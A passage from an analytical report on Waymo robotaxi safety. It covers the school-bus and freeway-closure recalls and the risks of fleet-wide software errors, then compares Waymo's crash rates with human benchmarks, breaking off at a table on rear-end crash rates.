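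Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a release of 20 August, installed widely in mid-September, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. A human driver might also move aside for a bus, but would be unlikely to do so while children were getting off it.

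Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded away. Its engineers identified the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It had linked 12 traffic citations to the error and knew of no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by the time of the recall. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a lawyer for the district, who found it alarming that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because the rollout only began that day. Later cases are stronger evidence. The district's count had reached 23 by late January, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety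 Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. In one case, on 19 December, a Waymo drove on while a child was preparing to cross the road to a bus with its stop arm out.

A case from 12 January 2026 shows how the same violation can still happen another way after a repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 a.m. an empty Waymo met a school bus coming the other way on a wide Austin street and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed.

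Waymo's software had worked well until it accepted the agent's answer. The November fix stopped cars from prioritizing clearing the way, but it could not correct an agent who misjudged the scene. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the agent was wrong.

The human drivers of the other five vehicles made the same error together, possibly from a common cause. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median. State laws differ on whether drivers must stop for a bus on a road that wide, so some of the five may not have known that Texas requires it. Others may have followed the car in front.

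Human drivers pass stopped school buses illegally about 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based estimate that Blad cites from the association of state officials who oversee pupil transport. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local news station that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he was confident they did better than human drivers. That may be true, but checking it requires the rate of violations per encounter for both groups, because a national yearly total can't be compared with a few dozen incidents in two cities.

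On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had completed the repair. The repair therefore did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, whereas the period since then includes roughly nine months of school. If violations had fallen from ten a month to five, there would have been 20 before the repair and 45 after it, so more than two-thirds would have come after a repair that halved the rate. The investigation and the publicity probably also led people to report more violations.

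NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a witness as well as a violation.

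### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones also continued after a repair. In five incidents in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo took its cars off the freeways and wrote new software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when a car might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

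The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November.

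The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco met a traffic break, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked its way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being "plenty confused" by a first traffic break. Hogan did not know the procedure but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer weaving with lights on probably did not want to be passed. Koopman thinks machine learning lacks this ability to handle a new situation.

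California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. It filed a recall over the closed lanes on 19 November and announced it the next day. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, and that its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

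Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The department called them recurring and pointed out that they followed earlier corrective action. The department's view is more convincing. Three people who drove into the same closure might have had separate reasons or followed one another, but three cars with the same software, from a fleet that had done much the same in April and May, very probably share a fault. Still, the incidents may not all have the same cause. Missing a ramp sign is a different failure from driving between cones, and Waymo has not published a cause for the November cases.

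A second recall filed on the same day concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A person would assume that an officer hidden by a passing van still wanted traffic to wait. Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

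### What a fleet gains and risks

The main advantage of shared software is that one repair reaches every car. Waymo took 12 days to change how 3,067 cars behaved around school buses, and 13 days for the construction-zone update. No driver training works as quickly or uniformly, and most drivers never hear about other drivers' mistakes. A company can also withdraw all its cars from a type of road at once, as Waymo did in November, but there is no practical way to do this with every person who misreads traffic cones.

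A software update can also give every car in a fleet the same new error. Before 20 August 2025, Waymo's feature for giving way to priority vehicles had not made its cars drive off early from stopped school buses. After one release, thousands of cars were liable to do it. The usual protection is to install new software on a few cars first, which works well against common errors but not rare ones. Suppose that a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, and that a new release makes a car drive off early once in 500 encounters. A trial on 2% of the cars would meet 100 buses a week and produce one violation every five weeks on average. A four-week trial would have a 45% chance of producing none. If the release then went to the whole fleet, the cars would commit about ten violations a week.

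A failed repair can do extra harm by making the company confident enough to lift its precautions. Waymo's freeway restrictions in May kept its cars away from the cones. In June, Waymo lifted the restrictions because it had new software. Every car went back to the same roads, and the incidents recurred there.

Some shared errors also have a combined effect that separate errors do not, as when the cars requested help at the same time during the San Francisco power outage.

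### Testing a repair beyond the recorded scene

After a collision, engineers can replay the recorded scene in simulation until the new software gets it right. Passing this test is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the repair will work elsewhere. Software that handles one backwards pickup in Phoenix might still misjudge a boat on a trailer or a van being towed at a sharper angle. Better evidence would come from testing the software on variations that the engineers did not use to design the repair. If it passes the original scene but fails many of the variations, the repair is too specific to that scene. Volvo's 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement in Tempe were a small test of this type, although all of them used the same road.

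The variations a tester chooses depend on how broadly the tester defines the situation. Waymo defined the school bus problem by its cause, a car giving too much weight to clearing the way, and its cars could have fully passed a test of that cause alone. The school district cared about cars passing stopped buses for any reason, so a test using its definition would also have included wrong answers from remote agents.

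The June repair had a similar limit. Waymo says the repair improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Police traffic breaks can also happen outside construction zones, and public accounts of the one on Interstate 280 do not mention a construction zone. If there was none, that improvement would not have applied, even though the car was dealing with emergency vehicles.

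Results on the road are the other main source of evidence, as long as they include the number of encounters. If none of *n* independent encounters ends in failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation would put the rate below roughly 1 in 1,000. However, encounters with one fleet are not fully independent, and passing the same bus stop 3,000 times would provide much less evidence than passing 3,000 different ones. "No citations since March" can't be turned into a rate because it doesn't include the number of encounters.

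Engineers also need to check a repair for new errors. Cars that wait more strictly for school buses might sit for ten minutes behind a bus with a broken stop arm, and cars that avoid every row of cones might stop in an open fast lane. The check should compare total harm before and after the repair, in ordinary traffic as well as in the situation the repair was for.

Before California lifts its restriction, Waymo must give the department sufficient evidence that its cars recognise and safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). This condition covers much more than the closure near Burlingame, but its value will depend on what counts as sufficient. A convincing demonstration would use closures that highway crews had laid out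 on a test track without showing Waymo's engineers beforehand, with some cones missing or knocked over, as they often are on real roads.

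## Comparing crash statistics when the errors differ

A self-driving fleet can make errors that no attentive person would make and still hurt fewer people than the drivers it replaces. To check, researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on comparable roads, which requires mileage as well as crash counts. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled, but the fleet had grown so much that the rate per mile fell.

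Even crash rates can mislead. A fair comparison defines a crash the same way for human and machine drivers, uses data from similar roads, and accounts for unreported human crashes.

### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any physical contact with an automated vehicle. One of the reports Teoh and colleagues read was about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

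Human crashes usually enter the statistics only if someone reports them to the police. The law typically requires a report if there is an injury or at least $1,000 of damage, but many drivers don't report crashes that meet this threshold, often to protect their insurance premiums. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the true number would be about 47% higher than the reported number. Waymo corrects its human benchmark for injury crashes in this way, but not its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate how often people crash.

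Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company's records list each of its own vehicles that crashed, so the fair comparison is with crashed human-driven vehicles. Counting vehicles gives a much higher human benchmark. Waymo notes that US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

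Location makes an even bigger difference. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars operate, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparison with a national average would make a San Francisco fleet look more dangerous than it is. Waymo therefore uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then, the benchmark understates how often people would crash driving the same hours.

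### Waymo's totals and an independent study

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. The numbers below are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
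| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

These counts include every crash, whoever was at fault. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and the crash reports it uses are available from NHTSA. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the first row would still show about 74% fewer crashes.

Teoh and colleagues' July 2026 study is a useful check because the insurance institute built its own benchmark and chose for itself which crashes to count. It compares an earlier and smaller sample, about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, with 222 billion miles driven by humans. Besides the 68% drop in police-reportable crashes, the researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure.

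That agreement is partly luck. In San Francisco, the institute compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Those drivers had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is five times as high, and the correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. The rest is mainly because Waymo's benchmark covers dense city streets, while the institute's also includes suburbs. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than people against the institute's benchmark and 90% fewer against the company's. The company's choice of streets is probably closer to where its cars drive, but the institute's figure is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on a model of how risk varies between districts.

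Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so neither shows how Waymo compares with an attentive one. No one has measured how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. A rough substitute is to remove the third of crashes that IIHS, in its 2020 study, thought would be prevented if drivers perceived better and were never incapacitated. That would lower the expected number of injury crashes from 1,024 to about 690, and Waymo's 183 would still be 73% fewer. The one-third figure comes from crashes between 2005 and 2007, so this is only an indication.

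Newer cars are also a demanding comparison because they have better safety equipment. Waymo cites a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer safety equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

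Empty cars explain somewhat more, because they have nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury count without any better driving. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that the institute judged police-reportable, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the Waymo was occupied. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, though empty seats affect the institute's 68% figure least, since it includes crashes without injuries.

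### How the institute coded the crash reports

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA. Many were duplicates or updates, which left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person had been driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also excluded two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left a final sample of 736.

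For each of these, the three researchers read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the same incident to the police if the car had no visible sensors or company name. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where all three differed. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, and counted every "maybe" against the automated cars.

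The result depends heavily on this coding step. The sample included 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the human rate of 4.06. After coding, 64 remained, or 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have put the Waymo rate 88% below the human rate.

Their judgement was subjective, and they knew that every report concerned an automated car. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the records, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They take this as evidence that the coding was consistent and, if anything, unfavourable to the automated cars. But 16% of such a large group is about 92 incidents, more than the number of clear "yes" cases. Police may have attended some of those only because a driverless car was stopped in the road.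 If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting only the incidents with police involvement would give about 83 crashes, a rate 59% below the human one. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but only a very different reading of the reports would eliminate it.

### Which types of crash became rarer

Waymo also publishes its injury crashes by type, and the types have not all fallen by a similar amount. One might expect them to if automated cars simply drove like careful people.

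| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
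| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

(The rows add up to slightly less than the totals. Waymo's injury table has no row for head-on crashes, which may account for the difference.)

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the listed human crashes and 53% of Waymo's, even though Waymo has about half as many of them per mile. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates for the other crash types are lower still, compared with human drivers. A headline could accurately report that rear-end collisions make up three times as large a share of robotaxi crashes, but readers would probably conclude that robotaxis have more of them.

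Waymo's table does not separate front-to-rear crashes in which its car struck the vehicle ahead from those in which another vehicle struck its car from behind. Teoh and colleagues separated them for crashes between two vehicles. In 50 million miles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, and other drivers ran into them from behind 13 times. At human rates, each number would have been about 22. The two human rates are the same by definition, since each such crash has one driver in front and one behind.

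Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 98%. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no real difference. We should expect some gap between the two reductions even from a perfect driver, who would never hit the car in front but could still be hit by a tailgater at a red light.

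It is unclear how many of those drivers hit a Waymo because it had braked or stopped for no good reason. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious, as in October, when one stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. This fits the crash table well, since crashes from speeding, running lights or leaving the road have nearly vanished, and the largest remaining group is the one that needless stops would add to.

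### Crashes prevented and crashes introduced

A lower total is the result of two changes that nobody can observe separately:

net change = crashes prevented − crashes introduced

An automated car prevents a crash when it avoids one that a human driver would have had on the same trip, and introduces a crash when it has one that a human driver would have avoided. Waymo's figures give a net reduction of 841 injury crashes, which could mean 841 prevented and none introduced, or 941 prevented and 100 introduced.

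Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, so they introduced at most 183 new ones. If all 183 were new, the cars prevented all 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers. The number prevented therefore lies between 841 and 1,024. Even in the worst case, the fleet prevented more than five injury crashes for each one it introduced.

The same calculation is less reassuring for front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169, so the cars prevented between 81 and 169 crashes and introduced between 0 and 88 new ones. If needless stops caused 30 of the 88, for example, eliminating them would raise the reduction in this type from 48% to 66%, but the total reduction would rise only from 82% to 85%. An engineer who watched only the total could easily overlook a fault that caused a third of the most common remaining type of crash.

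To narrow the range, someone has to judge what a human driver would have done in each crash. Attentive-driver models are one way to do this, but they can't show whether a human driver would have gotten into that position.

### Errors that have not happened yet

A new type of error may be so rare that it hasn't yet caused a crash. Its absence from crash records is evidence that it is rare, and statistical methods can estimate how rare.

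The 3/*n* limit for school bus encounters also applies to miles. If an error causes crashes independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which is about 5% when *rn* is 3.

With 271.3 million miles, the limit is 1.1 per 100 million miles, which happens to equal the US death rate for 2025. Mileage alone therefore can't rule out a type of fatal crash that has never happened to a Waymo but could kill as many people per mile as all US traffic crashes combined. This is an upper limit, and most errors that have never occurred are presumably far rarer. To lower the limit to a tenth of the death rate, the fleet would have to drive a total of about 2.7 billion miles without such a crash. It added 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would need about 12 more years, though the fleet is still growing.

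The national death rate is an imprecise benchmark because it includes rural highways and freeways. In the institute's study, human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would have produced about one. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result over that distance.

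Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate gives about six fatal crashes. The difference would be statistically convincing only if Waymo had no more than one. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It groups them with serious injuries, which were far fewer than expected. Fewer deaths are therefore likely but not certain, because a new type of error could be unusually deadly.

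### When crashes come in groups

These limits, like the confidence intervals that Waymo publishes, assume that crashes are independent of each other. Human crashes mostly are, but crashes caused by a shared error are not, as when two Waymos hit the same towed pickup within minutes. Two such collisions give less information than two unrelated ones because they count the same error twice.

The table shows how much this could matter. The figures in the middle column are based on the assumption that every crash is independent, and those in the last on the assumption that crashes always come in groups of three with a common cause. Both columns use the human benchmark as if it were exact.

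| What happened in 271.3 million miles | 95% range if crashes are independent | 95% range if they come in threes |
|---|---|---|
| 183 injury crashes (82% fewer than expected) | 79% to 85% fewer | 77% to 86% fewer |
| 3 serious-injury crashes (95% fewer) | 85% to 99% fewer | 71% to nearly 100% fewer |
| No crashes of some new type | At most 1.1 per 100 million miles | At most 3.3 per 100 million miles |

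Grouping hardly affects the result for injury crashes, since 61 separate causes are still plenty, but it matters for rare events. The three serious crashes would count as one piece of evidence, and a type of error that had never occurred could be three times as harmful, because each occurrence would cause three crashes. The group size of three is hypothetical, and nothing public suggests that Waymo's injury crashes are linked to that extent. Most of the shared errors found so far, such as those around school buses and closed lanes, caused no known collisions.

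Software updates create a different dependence. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software, and a good record with old versions doesn't guarantee that the next one will be as safe. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would give less certain results, but readers can still compare successive editions of its data. The edition for the period to March 2026 implies 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles. The cars therefore had about 27 more in the next 50.7 million, or 0.53 per million miles compared with 0.71 before. Late reports may raise the newer rate. So far there is no sign that recent software is worse, but a fault in a release from last month would not show up in these figures yet.

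### What crash counts leave out

Most of the incidents that led people to suspect a strange kind of error did not end in crashes. CNN (2026) searched public records, including calls for service, police reports and city council meetings, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had trouble with everyday situations. In Austin, a car appeared to cross a double yellow line and drive on the wrong side of the road. In Phoenix, one drove onto light rail tracks with a passenger inside, who got out safely. CNN calls these incidents only a snapshot, because federal and state rules do not require Waymo to track near misses fully. An Arizona bill that would have required companies to report near misses failed.

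SFist (2026), summarising the same investigation, reports that many of the complaints came from San Francisco. Residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Police were often called out to stalled cars. Waymo staff also asked for welfare checks on passengers who would not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its rides, and that it has cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

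Without a comparable count of human near misses, CNN's analysis of "hundreds of incidents" can show what sorts of trouble driverless cars cause, but not whether they cause more of it than people do. Waymo told CNN that it completes more than half a million rides a week, so the number is small for its mileage. The records surely omit most near misses, but a driverless car is conspicuous and has a company's name on it, so someone who sees it drift over a yellow line may film it or complain to the city. Few people would report a human driver for the same thing.

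Crash counts also leave out some collisions. To match police data, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If a robotaxi stops suddenly in a traffic lane, and the driver behind swerves around it and hits a cyclist, Waymo's comparison leaves out the crash unless something touches the robotaxi. Police data also leave out human drivers who cause crashes in this way, but the comparison is fair only if both groups cause such crashes equally often, and cars that stop in unexpected places may well cause more. Waymo points out that its figures include collisions in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but they still omit crashes like the one with the cyclist.

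Still, these omissions would have to be enormous to reverse the result. Waymo's cars would need to have caused about 841 more injury crashes without being touched than human drivers cause in the same way. Many of CNN's hundreds of incidents were merely disruptive. The incidents are a better guide to harms that an injury count can't include, such as a delayed ambulance.

Minor collisions can also go unreported. The Frisc compared Waymo's reports to California's motor vehicle department with known incidents in San Francisco. Waymo had reported a car hitting a raccoon and another running over a vacuum cleaner, but not the collisions that killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat and fatally injured a dog. No person was hurt, so these omissions don't affect the injury figures, but they are a reason to be cautious about any count of minor collisions.

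### Freeways and other companies

Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. The institute also excluded freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas it studied, so neither result applies to a substantial part of ordinary driving.

There is no good reason to assume that the 82% would hold on freeways. Crashes at intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars have avoided, and that advantage would matter less on freeways, which have no crossing traffic. Needless stops, the most common remaining mistake, are also far more dangerous at 65 mph than at 25. Waymo's cars may well be safer than people on freeways too, but the evidence will take longer to collect because their freeway service is suspended.

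Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. The limited data in the crash reports suggest that fleets differ. IIHS judged 35% of Cruise's crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's, which could mean that Cruise's cars had worse crashes or only that they had fewer trivial ones. A statement that "self-driving cars" have 82% fewer injury crashes therefore applies only to one company's cars, in five metropolitan areas, away from freeways.

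Even Waymo needs new evidence in each new place. In Austin, the institute found a crash rate 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The first figure was mostly noise, as the institute's warning about the small sample implied, and an early result in the next city, good or bad, could be noise too.

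### Whether a net gain is enough

Some critics accept that the totals matter but think they measure the wrong thing. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Philip Koopman describes a tension between "potential net statistical safety gains" and specific unsafe behaviours, such as putting schoolchildren in danger. He thinks people will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident because society will demand it, even if this isn't the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. He also considers Waymo's claims overstated, and expects it to take years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale.

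He is right that the mileage is still too small to draw conclusions about deaths, but his doubt is harder to defend for injuries. A separate institute, using its own benchmark, found 81% fewer injury crashes, and a reduction remains after every correction considered here. Its size is still debatable, particularly in San Francisco.

The reply to Koopman is that refusing a large net safety gain also hurts people, even though they cannot be identified. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, welcomed the institute's study. GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complains in the association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. Smart Cities Dive quotes him warning against "overreactions caused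 by a single viral video". Waymo cites modelling in which the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, found that putting cars that drive slightly better than humans on the road early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's cars drive about 51 million miles every three months. If the whole fleet stopped for that long and human drivers covered the same miles, they would have about 160 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars would, using Waymo's benchmark, or about 60 more using the institute's. Either is a large increase to accept in order to prevent errors that have mostly injured nobody.

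However, this is an argument against withdrawing the fleet, which regulators seldom propose. They usually want the company to fix a particular fault, or to keep the cars off one type of road until it has. A bus driver with twenty years of safe driving still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. Similarly, a good overall record is a reason to keep the cars running while engineers fix a dangerous behaviour, but not a reason to leave it unfixed, especially when a software update can remove it from every car in two weeks. Koopman's incident-by-incident approach works well for deciding what a company must fix, but poorly for deciding whether a city is better off with the cars, because it doesn't count the crashes they prevent.

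A net gain in safety can also move risk from some people to others. A fleet might prevent 100 injuries a year among people in cars and cause 20 more among pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 80, but pedestrians, who may never ride in a robotaxi, would be worse off and could fairly object. Waymo's data show no such shift onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, whose injury crashes have all fallen by more than 80%. But the published categories are broad, so a pedestrian total that fell from 93 to 7 could still include a new danger to wheelchair users or to children getting off a school bus. Both groups appear in complaints about Waymo's cars, but the table doesn't list them separately.

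## What other road users expect and how people judge strange errors

Whether a strange error ends in a crash depends partly on the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around the car, who have to guess what it will do next. They usually assume that whoever controls a vehicle sees roughly what they see. A cyclist passing a side road expects the driver waiting there to have noticed the bicycle. A pedestrian who sees a ball roll into the road expects approaching drivers to see it too and slow down.

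Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction at Stockholm University, argues that people "count on others to see things the same way" as they do. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), he contrasts this with software that sorts the world into categories such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. The software may classify a person running after a bus and a person marching in a demonstration simply as pedestrians, though any driver would expect them to move differently. A car that treats them alike will sometimes brake late or stop unnecessarily, and people nearby will not expect it.

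### How surprise uses up a safety margin

Researchers can put a number on surprise. The simplest measure in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* is surprisal:

S = −log P

Here P is the probability that an observer gave to an event before it happened. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that the car ahead will brake as a traffic light changes, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will brake hard on an empty road. With logarithms to base 2, the first event has a surprisal of 1 bit and the second about 10 bits. Surprise depends on the observer as well as the event, so a driver who has often followed robotaxis may be less surprised by a sudden stop than a driver who has never seen one.

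The effect on a following car is easy to calculate. Two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph), the second 1.5 seconds behind the first. Each covers 13.9 metres a second, so the gap is 20.8 metres. The first car brakes hard, and the second brakes equally hard once its driver has reacted. Since both need the same distance to stop, the second car uses up the gap only while its driver is reacting:

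space left = speed × (time gap − reaction time)

The first three reaction times below come from an influential review published in 2000, as summarised in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016). The last one adds half a second for a glance away from the road.

| What the following driver experiences | Reaction time | Distance covered before braking | Space left at the end |
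|---|---|---|---|
| Braking that the driver fully expects | 0.75 s | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| An unexpected but common event, such as brake lights | 1.25 s | 17.4 m | 3.5 m |
| A surprise | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | None |
| A surprise during a half-second glance away | 2.0 s | 27.8 m | Collision at about 35 km/h |

(The collision speed assumes that both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared.)

When the driver behind doesn't expect a robotaxi to brake, an otherwise comfortable gap disappears. The robotaxi can preserve some of that gap by stopping gently. If it slowed at 3 metres per second squared, a driver who took the full 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would stay at least about 15 metres behind.

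Fixed reaction times are a simplification, however. Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a vehicle closed on the one ahead. They found that drivers typically began braking less than a second after the situation became urgent, and sooner when it was more urgent. They measured urgency by how fast the image of the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view, relative to its size. In the example, half a second after the first car starts braking at 7 metres per second squared, the gap has shrunk by less than a metre and the image is growing by only 18% a second. After a full second, it is growing by 40% a second. Part of an apparently slow reaction is therefore time when the driver had little to see except brake lights, which come on constantly in city traffic.

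A newer model shows how a driver's reaction time might divide into stages. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), Schumann, Engström and colleagues from Delft University of Technology and Waymo simulated a driver at 54 km/h with the same 1.5-second gap. When the car ahead braked hard, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive it, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to abandon the current plan, and 0.2 seconds to move from the accelerator to the brake. The total was 1.4 seconds, and the simulated driver stopped in time.

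The model initially predicts that other drivers will follow the usual norms, which can lead to crashes. In one test, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at a moderate angle. The simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs, partly because it kept predicting that the other car would return to its own lane. Most people who faced the same situation in a driving simulator also crashed. Letting the model consider ten times as many possible manoeuvres cut its crash rate to 52%, so its limited search for manoeuvres also contributed. If people are this slow to stop expecting normal behaviour from a car heading straight at them, they will probably also be slow to recognise that the car in front is stopping for no reason.

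### Cars struck from behind

Other vehicles hit early automated test cars from behind more often than they hit ordinary cars, as one would expect if needless stops surprise following drivers. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reviewed 256 crash reports that companies filed with California between October 2014 and March 2020. He compared them with recordings from a study of more than 3,500 people driving their own cars, which he weighted by age to match American drivers. Unlike police records, those recordings also captured minor bumps.

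| Vehicles | Times struck from behind per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
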